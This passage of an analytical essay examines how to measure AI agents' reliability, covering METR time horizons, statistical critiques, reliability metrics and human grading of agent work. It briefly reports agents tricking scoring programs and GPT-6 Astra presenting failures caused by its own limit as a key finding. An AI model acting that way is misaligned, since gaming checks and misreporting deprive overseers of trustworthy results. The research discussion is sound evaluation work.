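Defenders of the comparison can reply that an agent usually finishes much sooner than an employee, and that a company can test it on a scale that would be impractical for a person. An analyst who needs four hours per report would take almost 15 weeks to produce the 149 results needed to show a success rate above 98%, and would learn along the way. Copies of an agent could redo 149 past analyses in a day without affecting any client, and repeat the test whenever the model changed.

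Agents' speed also makes duplicate work affordable. Garza and colleagues' pooled error rate was about half as high when two people typed in the same data and a third settled the differences. Few companies would pay two analysts to write the same sales report, but having two agents write it costs little. A manager could then read only the parts where the two versions differ, but would still miss any errors they share.

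Testing an agent at scale requires correct answers to compare its results with, but people wrote the past analyses that supply them. If 5% of those analyses contain serious errors, an agent that got everything right would appear only 95% reliable. To show 98% reliability, the company would first have to investigate the cases where the agent's results and the old analyses disagree, which could reveal mistakes in both.

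Managers arguably shouldn't demand perfection from an agent while accepting unread spreadsheets that probably contain errors. Epoch AI argues that real tasks often require a success rate of 95% or more, but admits that the right general figure is unclear. A company that wants to use its employees as the standard could give its analysts and the agent the same set of past cases. Someone who doesn't know which results are whose could then grade them by the same definition of failure and record how often each gave a warning. The employees' success rate might be well above or well below 80%.

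## Test results on tasks that take people hours

METR's tests suggest that the best AI agents of November 2026 succeed at roughly 85% to 90% of well-specified software tasks that take a person four hours, which would put them above the informal 80% threshold. But the figure is read from a curve, and plausible errors in the human timings behind that curve could put it above or below 80%. Agents also do worse on work that calls for judgement, where success is much harder to measure.

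### From test runs to a time horizon

METR has calculated horizons in much the same way since 2025:

1. Skilled professionals attempt a task while METR times them. The task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if three people finish in two, four and eight hours, the human time is four hours.
2. The agent attempts the task in six separate runs, and a program scores each run as a success or a failure.
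3. METR searches the runs for cases where the agent tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work. Several people review the suspicious runs and correct the scores.
4. METR fits a curve to the agent's results on all the tasks and reads the 50% and 80% horizons from it.

The human time used to measure a task's length has to come from a single coherent job. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so 20 sales analyses that take four hours each don't make an 80-hour task.

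The curve has the formula

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where t is the human time in minutes and p is the agent's success rate. The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds of success, so a success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. For a given slope, a more capable agent has a higher α. The slope β determines how quickly the odds worsen as tasks get longer, because each doubling of the human time divides them by e^β.

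METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong (tdo, 2025). Each was about a quarter longer than the previous record.

These two numbers determine the slope, β. Raising the success rate from 50% to 80% increases the log-odds from 0 to ln 4, or 1.386. Shortening the task from 137 minutes to 25 takes log₂(137/25), or 2.45, halvings. So β is 1.386/2.45, or about 0.565, and each doubling of the task's length divides GPT-5's odds of success by e^0.565, or about 1.76.

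For a 99% success rate, a task has to be only about half a minute long. A 99% success rate means odds of 99 to 1, and ln 99 is 4.595. Each halving of task length adds 0.565 to the log-odds of success, so the task has to be 4.595/0.565, or 8.13, halvings shorter than the 50% horizon of 137 minutes.

| Success rate | Human time on GPT-5's curve |
|---|---|
| 26% | 8 hours |
| 39% | 4 hours |
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
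| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes |
| 95% | 3.7 minutes |
| 98% | 1.2 minutes |
| 99% | 0.5 minutes |

If the curve were right, a manager who needed 98% reliability could have left GPT-5 unchecked only on jobs that take a person about a minute, and such jobs can take longer to explain to an agent than to do.

These figures also help explain why METR doesn't publish horizons above 80%. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, nearly all of them free of faults. It would also require very short tasks, which are harder to design and to time people on. The result would depend heavily on METR's choice of method.

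The formula also assumes that success approaches 100% as tasks get shorter. An agent that misread one instruction in fifty, even on the shortest tasks, would never reach 99%, and the curve would not show this. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar rate to those at 50% and 80%, since those two trends are so alike. This prediction does not establish how long the horizons at higher success rates are now.

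### Why METR needed longer tasks

METR can only measure an agent's horizon if some of the test tasks are too hard for it. The original suite had 14 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and the version that METR introduced in January 2026 had 31. In its February progress report, METR (2026) described even this version as nearly saturated, meaning that the best agents were solving almost all of its tasks. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

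Thirty-one tasks are too few to estimate an agent's success rate precisely. If an agent solved 25 of them (81%), the 90% confidence interval for its success rate on long software jobs would run from about 65% to 91%, even if the tasks were a random sample of such jobs. Repeated runs and closely related tasks do little to narrow this interval, because their results aren't independent.

METR partly answered the objection that it had too few long tasks to support its estimates. When it introduced the January version, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. The new estimates generally fell within the old confidence intervals, even though the number of long tasks had more than doubled. This supports the estimates for models whose horizons were a few hours long, but it is little evidence for the estimates of models that could already do most of the long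 tasks.

### Results from November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite includes more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's reporting.

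*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing an article in The Information, that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that leading models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. METR's January estimate was 4.3 months for the period since 2023, and the original estimate was seven months for the period since 2019. Because the three figures cover different periods, they suggest that progress has accelerated, not that the earlier estimates were wrong.

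The working-week horizon is presumably measured at 50% reliability, the level METR uses for its main trend. It fits that trend well, because GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, doubling every 3.6 months, would have grown to about 41 hours in the fifteen months between its release and the update.

If an agent has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, its chance of completing the four-hour sales analysis depends on the slope, or how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were between a quarter and a sixth as long as 50% horizons, and GPT-5's was about 1/5.5 as long. The table applies these ratios to an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours. The table's entries are extrapolated from the formula, not measured by METR.

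| Ratio of 80% to 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Success rate on four-hour tasks | 98% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 10 hours | 91% | 49 minutes |
| 1/5.5, as for GPT-5 | 7.3 hours | 87% | 20 minutes |
| 1/6 | 6.7 hours | 86% | 16 minutes |

An agent like this would exceed the informal threshold on four-hour tasks. Whether the manager can stop checking still depends on how much time an error would lose. If a check takes half an hour and catches every error, skipping it at an 87% success rate is justified only when catching an error would save less than about three and three-quarter hours. If an error would lead someone to order the wrong stock and lose 25 hours, the manager would need a 98% success rate to stop checking, which this agent would reach only on tasks of 16 to 49 minutes.

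Each doubling of the horizon modestly raises the success rate on tasks of a given length. With GPT-5's slope, one doubling would raise the rate on four-hour tasks from 87% to 92%. To succeed on 98% of them, an agent would need a 50% horizon of roughly 200 to 600 hours. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months and the slope stayed the same, agents would reach that range in eight to fourteen months. That is a long extrapolation from a part of the curve that METR considers too uncertain to publish.

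### Tasks that need judgement

Most of METR's long tasks have answers that a program can check. Developers can also train models on such tasks by automatically rewarding correct answers. This method, called reinforcement learning, has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

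The November update therefore included tasks in which people had to judge the result. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability for METR's researchers to score. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of these tests useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments less well than people did.

Models are also improving at judgement-heavy work, though reports differ on how far they have come. Faisal reports that no model clears the bar on it. Newsroom America reports that METR rated newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Matt Putz of METR expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on work that is hard to verify. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has studied agent reliability, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell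 short on them.

The sales analysis contains both kinds of work. A program can check whether the totals add up, but someone has to decide which returns to exclude and whether a fall in sales deserves a warning. The agent is probably less reliable at these decisions than at the arithmetic, and the manager is less likely to notice when it gets them wrong. The success rate p and the detection rate d in the no-check formula would therefore both be lower than for the software tasks.

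Horizons also vary between fields, and METR expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. If an agent had a 40-hour horizon for software but a four-hour horizon for sales analysis, it would get half of the manager's analyses wrong. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks and when people graded the work as a whole. Horizons also appear shorter in AI companies' records of their own work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's results are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

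### How sensitive the estimates are

The results depend on several choices METR made in analysing its data. In March, METR (2026) reported a mistake in its regularization, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from taking an extreme shape when there is little data. Correcting it shortened the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on older models. When an agent solves nearly every task, there are few failures to show where its curve should fall, so the result depends more on METR's assumptions.

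The most thorough outside analysis is *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by two statisticians, Nguyen and Fithian (2026). They used METR's results for 26 AI models on the 228 tasks of the January suite. METR's formula assumes that every doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data. They fitted each version of the curve to four-fifths of the groups of related tasks, tested how well it predicted success on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every group had been used for testing.

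They found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Outside this range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with task length. So an agent whose horizon grew from 3 to 30 minutes improved much less than one whose horizon grew from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold. Their two new versions of the curve beat their baseline on all twelve accuracy measures, including those that tested the 80% horizons. Most of the gain came from models with 50% horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, all the curves were nearly the same.

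GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes falls inside the flat stretch. If five-minute tasks are almost as hard as 25-minute ones, shortening a task does little to improve reliability, and the 90% and 95% horizons calculated above for GPT-5 may be too long. Even an agent with an 80% horizon of seven hours, well beyond the flat stretch, has a 98% horizon of 20 minutes, which falls inside it.

METR normally fits a separate slope for each model, but one of its researchers had also tried giving all models the same slope. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed that the common slope predicted results better on all but one of the twelve measures, and they used this version as their comparison. With a common slope, every model's 80% horizon is the same fraction of its 50% horizon, so a manager comparing two agents would learn no more about their reliability from their 80% horizons than from their 50% horizons.

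Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They also estimated each model's ability without converting it into hours. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's horizons. METR's horizons may therefore be a good way to rank agents by capability, even where the hours themselves are doubtful.

Nguyen and Fithian are more cautious about extending the method. They saw no reason to expect the pattern in the existing tasks, which took people up to 30 hours, to continue in longer ones. The curve could turn flat again, as it does between two and thirty minutes, or become unusually steep. A horizon of a working week depends on these longer tasks. Human time was also a poor guide to whether AI would succeed when METR tried the method on questions about videos, and Nguyen and Fithian cite research that found the same across a broad range of work tasks.

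### Errors in the human timings

METR treats the time people need for each task as exactly known, but typically about four people attempted each task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timings, for example because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for this uncertainty.

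The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that makes all human times too long or too short by the same factor changes every horizon by the same proportion. The horizons themselves were less certain. Including the uncertainty in human times widened their confidence intervals by 14%, assuming that errors on different tasks were unrelated. If the errors were all in the same direction, and as large as the typical difference between one person's time and another's, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3.

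For an agent with a 40-hour horizon, that would mean anything from 17 to 92 hours. If its success rate fell with task length as steeply as GPT-5's, it would succeed on between 77% and 93% of four-hour tasks. Whether it meets an 80% standard on these tasks could therefore depend on whether METR happened to recruit fast or slow people.

METR's horizons may be too short because METR averages only the successful attempts, and people who fail might have needed much longer to finish. Accounting for the failed attempts lengthened the horizons by 28% to 47%. GPT-5's 50% horizon would have been about three hours instead of 2 hours 17 minutes.

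METR may have given harder tasks to more capable people. ErnestScribbler could not test for this possible bias and asked METR for the data to do so. If METR did assign tasks this way, the recorded times for hard tasks would be too short compared with those for easy ones, and the horizons of the best models would be too short compared with those of older models. Progress would then have been faster than METR reports.

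None of these corrections accounts for the difference between the outsiders METR timed and an analyst who knows the company. That difference could matter more than any of the statistical errors. The simplest way to avoid the problem is to measure the agent's success rate on the company's own tasks.

### Whether an agent fails the same tasks each time

GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, and failed in all six on another third. If each run had been an independent coin toss, only one task in 32 would have produced six identical results.

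Nguyen and Fithian found the same tendency in all the models and tasks they analysed. In 83% of cases, a model got the same result every time it attempted a task. If the runs had been independent, with the chances of success that METR's type of curve predicts, this would have happened in only about 60% of cases. Even the predicted figure is that high because many of the tasks were too easy or too hard for the model.

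The pattern affects what a manager can learn from one checked result. Suppose a task is near GPT-5's horizon, and tasks with mixed results succeed half the time. The first attempt has a 50% chance of success. If it succeeds, there is a two-in-three chance that the agent always gets this task right, and a second attempt has an 83% chance of success. If the first attempt fails, a retry has a 17% chance. If attempts were independent, the chance would stay at 50% in both cases.

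One success is good evidence that the agent will succeed when it repeats the task, and one failure is a good reason to give the task to someone else. But METR repeated exactly the same task each time, whereas a monthly sales analysis has new data and sometimes new problems. The manager can expect some of this consistency to carry over, though probably not all.

How much checking an agent with an 80% success rate needs also depends on its consistency. Two agents might each get 80% of results right across five monthly reports. One always gets the same four reports right and the fifth wrong. The other has a one-in-five chance of failing at each report every month. After a few months of checking, the manager could take the fifth report away from the consistent agent and stop checking the other four, but would have to keep checking all five from the inconsistent agent.

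### Other kinds of reliability

A group at Princeton has tried to measure these differences. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that a success rate alone is too little information about an agent, and add four properties that engineers look for in aircraft and nuclear reactors:

- Consistency: the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task.
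- Robustness: it still succeeds when a tool fails or someone words the request differently.
- Predictability: its stated confidence shows when it is likely to be wrong.
- Safety: it seldom breaks important rules, and does limited harm when it does.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The most recent included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. GAIA, a set of 165 tasks, required agents to browse the web and work with files. τ-bench simulated an airline's customer service, with agents changing bookings and issuing refunds. Neither consists of jobs that take people hours, so the results show how agents are unreliable, but not how often a four-hour analysis would go wrong.

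The customer-service tasks also illustrate METR's worry about broken tests. Earlier researchers had found errors, such as wrong answers in the scoring key, in 24 of the original 50 tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. The models' success rates were significantly higher on those 26 than on the full set. Nobody could have used the full set to tell a 95% reliable agent from an 80% reliable one.

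**Consistency.** Each model attempted every task five times. A task with success rate p scores (2p − 1)², and the model's consistency score is the average over all tasks. A task the model always completes or always fails scores 1, and one it completes half the time scores 0. Over many runs, the consistent agent with the five monthly reports would score 1 and the inconsistent one 0.36, although both succeed 80% of the time.

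Rabanser and colleagues found that consistency was low for all the models, including the newest. This doesn't necessarily conflict with METR's findings. By the same measure, GPT-5's results near its horizon would score between 0.67 and 0.81. That is much more consistent than coin tosses but well short of the 1 an engineer would want. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they know more ways to attempt a task. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order, and the time and computing power they used varied widely.

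The researchers tested robustness by making tools fail with a probability of 20%. Most models handled this well, and they also coped when data arrived in a different format. Rewording caused more trouble. The researchers wrote five equivalent versions of each instruction, and some models did noticeably worse on them, especially on the web tasks. A manager who rewords a request may therefore get a worse result even if the new wording is just as clear.

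**Predictability.** After each task, the agents rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and the researchers checked these ratings for calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds about as often as it expects to, so that results it rates at 80 are correct about 80% of the time. It discriminates well if it gives higher ratings to its correct results than to its faulty ones. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time and rates every result at 80 is perfectly calibrated, but the manager can't use its ratings to decide which of the week's twenty analyses to read. If its four faulty analyses always had the lowest ratings, the manager could read only those four.

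Calibration has improved in recent models, and Anthropic's Claude models did best. Discrimination has improved less. It got better on the customer-service tasks, but on the web tasks it showed no clear improvement and was worse in some of the newest models. Even in customer service, most models' confidence ratings were no better than chance for identifying correct results, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. An agent's own confidence is therefore a poor basis for deciding what to check, unless the company has tested it as Cho and Sun propose.

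The newest models broke the airline's rules much less often than older ones, and few violations were severe. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. GPT-4o, an older AI model, reviewed the records for violations and rated their severity, so any mistakes it made would affect these findings.

Rabanser and colleagues combined consistency, robustness and predictability into one reliability score and found that it improved only slightly over 24 months, while success rates rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely at all on the web tasks. They report safety separately because an average can hide rare disasters.

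Two agents that each succeed 80% or 90% of the time can still differ greatly in how easy their failures are to anticipate. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant when a person reviews its work, but unacceptable when nobody does. They accept that an agent that always succeeded would also be perfectly consistent, so reliability would need no separate attention, but they point out that today's agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks.

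The researchers acknowledge that their choice of measures is partly a matter of judgement. A manager may not care whether an agent reads the spreadsheet before or after the sales database, but the order of its actions counts towards the consistency score. They also tested each model with only one set of tools and instructions per benchmark, so the same models might be more or less reliable in a commercial product.

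## Agent work graded by professionals

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 solves 99% of the tasks in one software engineering benchmark but completes only 18% of the projects in a benchmark of freelance work, according to the autumn 2026 rankings of Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI. A program grades the software tasks by running tests on the code, while people judge whether a client would accept the freelance projects. The two benchmarks cover different work, so the difference in grading explains only part of the gap. But when researchers had both programs and people judge the same work, the people accepted much less of it than the programs did.

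### What automatic tests miss

The most direct comparison is METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). SWE-bench Verified is a standard test of 500 real problems in open-source software. An agent changes the code, and automated tests check whether the change fixes the problem. METR had four maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes a project adopts, review such changes for 95 of the problems across three projects, much as they would in their normal work. Most of the problems were small, and the original human fixes changed about 17 lines on average.

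The maintainers reviewed 296 changes by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. All but 31 of the changes had passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had adopted, and accepted only 68% of them. To adjust for this strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scored 50%.

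Even after that adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. On average, the models passed the tests on about 56% of the problems, but the maintainers would have accepted their changes on a little over 20%, or about 30% after the adjustment.

Some rejected changes didn't fix the problem, or fixed it but broke something else. Others worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Clumsy code usually does less harm than code that breaks a program, so the loss L in the no-check formula varies a lot between rejections. But if half of the changes that pass the tests are faulty, a ten-minute review that catches every fault is worthwhile whenever catching one saves more than 20 minutes.

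The agents had only one attempt at each problem, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments and revise the code. METR thinks better instructions could remove many of the quality problems, and doesn't treat the result as a fixed limit on what agents can do. The models are also more than a year old. METR saw weak evidence that acceptance by maintainers was rising more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when it counted only models that had been the best at their release. METR's staff had earlier reviewed one model's changes on 18 much larger tasks, and the agent did worse there too when people graded the work as a whole.

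Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* explains that programmers often write tests to confirm a specific change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works just as well. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample. The maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests on 27 problems and found a valid change for only one of those problems.

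Using an AI model as the judge doesn't solve the problem either. Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, developed the Remote Labor Index, the freelance test on which Fable 5.1 scored 18%. The center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt to replace the test's human judges with an agent that opens the files and decides whether a client would accept them. The researchers set the agent's threshold so that its acceptance rate for four earlier models matched the human judges' rate of 3.3%, then had it judge two newer models.

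| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could be useful for tracking progress. But it accepted two to three times as much of the new models' work as people did. One of GPT-5.5's projects suggests why. The client wanted a redesigned bathroom, with a 3D model and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator and a crude 3D model that didn't match it. Nobody can detect the mismatch without examining the geometry in the 3D file. Similarly, a manager who looks only at the charts in a sales analysis can't tell whether the agent drew them from the sales data.

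### Better than a professional, or good enough to use

In GDPval, the OpenAI test whose timings gave a delegation threshold of about 27%, experts compare a model's work with a professional's. GPT-5 won or tied 39% of these comparisons, and GPT-5.2 won or tied 72%, the figure Mollick used. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* says that GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts and that Claude Opus 4.6 probably did even better, yet the economic effects of AI remained muted.

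One reason could be that a model's work can beat a professional's without being usable. Suppose a model wins 80% of its comparisons on sales analyses because it writes more clearly and draws better charts. If the experts miss a wrong total, or forgive it because the other version has faults too, the model could win with analyses that nobody should send to a client. Conversely, a model that loses every comparison to an excellent analyst may still produce work that the manager would gladly use. A win rate therefore can't stand in for the success rate p in the no-check formula, because it depends on the professional's work as well as the model's.

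*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens et al., 2026), a study from MIT FutureTech, used a standard closer to a manager's, counting a result as a success if its quality was at least minimally sufficient. The study took more than 3,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, and workers in those occupations made over 17,000 evaluations of how well AI models did them.

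Mertens and colleagues estimated that models' success rate on tasks that take a person three to four hours rose from about 50% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 65% in the third quarter of 2025. They found little sign of the sharp drop in success rates on longer tasks that METR's time horizons show for software. If the trend continues, they expect models to succeed on most text-based tasks 80% to 95% of the time by 2029. Near-perfect success, or similar rates at a higher standard of quality, would take several more years.

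Their figures for three-to-four-hour tasks allow a rough estimate of when agents will reach 80% on work like the sales analysis. Between the two dates, the odds of success rose from even to about 1.9 to 1. If the odds kept multiplying at the same rate, they would reach 4 to 1, or 80%, in the first half of 2027. This estimate extrapolates from only two points. It also uses a low standard, "minimally sufficient", so a manager who wants analyses good enough to impress a client would have to wait longer.

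Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* is much stricter. Its 240 projects come from experienced freelancers on the hiring site Upwork and include architectural plans, animated advertisements, product designs, audio editing and data analysis. Half the projects took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the average was 28.9 hours. The median price was $200.

Each project has a written brief, the files needed to do the work and the freelancer's finished version. Three reviewers compare the agent's version with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether it fulfils the brief at least as well, so that a reasonable client would accept it. Their verdicts agree about 94% of the time.

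When the test came out, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%. In Scale Labs' autumn ranking, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 51 of the 240 projects (21.25%), one more than GPT-6 Astra (20.83%). Fable 5.1 followed with 43 (17.92%).

That is an eightfold improvement since the test's release, but agents still fail on nearly four projects in five. In the first round, Scale Labs found amateurish quality in 46% of the failures and incomplete work in 36%. Another 18% had technical problems such as corrupt or empty files, and 15% had inconsistencies, such as a house that changed shape from one view to the next. Some projects failed in more than one way. A client would notice most of these faults on opening the files, but would not notice so readily that an analysis had left out the returns.

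A success rate of 21% can be enough to justify delegation. By the formula p > t/H, trying the agent first on an 11.5-hour project saves time on average if briefing it and checking the result take less than about two hours and 25 minutes. This assumes that the check catches every unacceptable result and that the person then does the project from scratch. It would still not be sensible to send such work to a client unchecked.

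The Center for AI Safety found that the success rate did not fall as projects got longer, and if anything rose slightly, so choosing shorter projects wouldn't have helped. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art or coding that would take a person hours, but they fail at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music. When work varies this much, a manager learns more from the agent's record on a particular kind of job than from how long the job takes.

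### An 80% grade is not an 80% success rate

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes Epoch AI's November round of testing, in which Epoch gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own employees' work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though GPT-6.2 Astra's average grade was 65% and Claude Fable 5.2's was about 82%.

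By Epoch's standard for employees, Fable 5.2's success rate on these tasks was zero. The 82% figure is not a success rate, so it does not show that the model passed the informal 80% threshold.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains how Epoch graded AI models' work in its October round. Epoch writes a rubric listing the points on which it would judge an employee's work. A model's grade is the share of those points that its work satisfies, and only a grade of 100% means that Epoch could hand over the task. In that round, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Epoch would have rejected or revised every result if an employee had submitted it.

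GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but limited their output so tightly that 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models, although its own limit had caused them. A report like this could earn points for a sensible question, a clear method and tidy charts, even though a single mistake had made its main conclusion wrong.

Suppose a manager grades five sales analyses from each of two agents on ten points, and would use an analysis only if it satisfied all ten. The first agent satisfies eight points in every analysis. The second satisfies all ten in four analyses and none in the fifth. Both agents average 80%, but the manager can use four of the second agent's analyses and none of the first's.

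If only a perfect result counts as a success, the success rate can be anywhere from zero up to the average grade. It can't be higher, because every success adds a full 100% to the average. A more lenient manager might accept any analysis with a grade of at least m. Let g be the average grade and s the success rate. Successes have grades of at most 1 and failures have grades below m, so

g ≤ s + (1 − s)m, which gives s ≥ (g − m)/(1 − m)

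If the average grade is 80% and the pass mark is 60%, at least half of the analyses pass. The formula guarantees no minimum pass rate when the pass mark is 80% or higher.

The number of points also matters. An agent with an 82% chance of satisfying each of ten independent points would satisfy all ten only 14% of the time. To satisfy all ten 80% of the time, it would need a 98% chance on each.

Human work shows the same gap between grades and success. METR asked its maintainers to grade each change from 0% to 100% on how close it was to one they would accept. The human fixes averaged about 90%, and about 85% of them scored 80% or more, but the maintainers accepted only 68%. Counting any grade above 80% as a success raised the AI models' average success rate on the same code from a little over a fifth to about a third.

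A grade does help a manager estimate how much work is left. Suppose the four-hour sales analysis gets a grade of 82%. If the missing 18% of the points account for 18% of the work, finishing it takes 43 minutes. With half an hour of checking, the total is about an hour and a quarter. But Hong and colleagues warn that models may earn their points on the easier items. If the missing points account for half of the work, the total is two and a half hours. Delegation saves time in both cases, if someone finds out which points are missing.

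In Epoch's tests, the models struggled mostly with the harder parts of the work. In October they did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that needed judgement. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments. Hong reports that in November's research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. In the sales analysis, an agent might similarly produce correct tables but fail to mention that the largest customer has stopped buying.

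The models in the November round also preferred their own output to better work by people. The Center for AI Safety found that agents were too optimistic about their own results, so it had a separate agent criticise each draft until that agent approved it or the budget ran out. This improved the work, but Fable 5 still failed on 84% of the freelance projects. A manager therefore learns little by asking an agent whether its analysis is ready, and a second agent's criticism is more useful for improving a draft than for deciding whether to send it.

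Epoch now partly automates one task, making basic charts. Hong and colleagues removed it from the test because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. So Epoch requires a fully acceptable chart but accepts that the agent will sometimes fail to make one. That is reasonable if someone sees each chart before publication, since a bad chart is quick to spot and easy to redo.

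### Why the results differ so much

Scores in these studies range from zero to 72%, although all the models are capable and many of the tasks take people several hours.

| Study | Tasks | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, on code changes | 95 small software problems | A maintainer would adopt the change | A little over 20% on average, for models from 2024 and 2025 |
| Patwardhan and colleagues' GDPval | 220 tasks averaging almost seven hours | An expert prefers the model's work to a professional's, or calls it a tie | 72% for GPT-5.2 |
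| Mertens and colleagues | Text-based tasks, here those of three to four hours | A worker finds the quality at least minimally sufficient | About 65% in the third quarter of 2025 |
| Scale Labs, on freelance work | 240 projects, half of them longer than 11.5 hours | A client would accept the work, and it is at least as good as the freelancer's | 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Hong, on Epoch's work | Tasks from a research organisation | The work meets the standard for employees | None, with an average grade of about 82% for Claude Fable 5.2 |

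The age of the models can't explain the pattern. The two highest success rates came from 2025 models, and the two lowest results among the best models came from autumn 2026. Today's models would probably score higher on the older tests, which would widen the range further.

Much of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. Mertens and colleagues used only tasks that a model can do in text, which suits language models. Many of the freelance projects require an agent to operate design or video software, which agents still do poorly. Epoch removes a task from its test once a model can do it, so the test leans towards tasks that models can't yet do. The chart-making task would have counted as a success if Epoch had kept it. A score of zero therefore doesn't mean that models can do none of Epoch's work.

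The standards also differ, even for the same piece of work. Hong found that two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would, but that no model's work on any task met the standard for employees. An organisation that normally hires contractors for that job would have recorded two successes where Epoch recorded none. "Minimally sufficient" is presumably a lower standard than either. A manager who hears that an agent succeeds 80% of the time needs to know which standard was used.

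A third difference is how much information and help the agent gets. The freelance projects come with a full brief and all the necessary files, and Scale Labs left out work that involves talking to the client. Epoch's tasks require the model to gather some of the context itself, as an employee would. METR's maintainers commented on the code, but the agents had no chance to act on the comments. An agent might do considerably better than in any of these tests if it works with a manager for months and has access to last year's analyses and the manager's corrections, but it might do worse if it gets only one vague sentence of instructions.

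Finally, most of these studies give no credit for partial work. An agent that finishes 95% of an animated advertisement but cuts off the last few seconds gets the same failing result as one that delivers an empty file. Epoch's grades do include partial credit, which is why they are much higher than its success rate. Benchmark scores are no substitute for either the grades or the success rate. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results, but their grades on Epoch's own work were 17 points apart.

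Before reading any results, a manager who wants a success rate for the sales analysis can decide which faults would make an analysis unusable. Recording a pass or fail on that basis, alongside any grade, avoids some of the confusion, though the result still depends on how strict the judge is. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of the fixes that their projects had already adopted, so the human programmers would also have missed an 80% threshold.

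## Success rates inside AI companies

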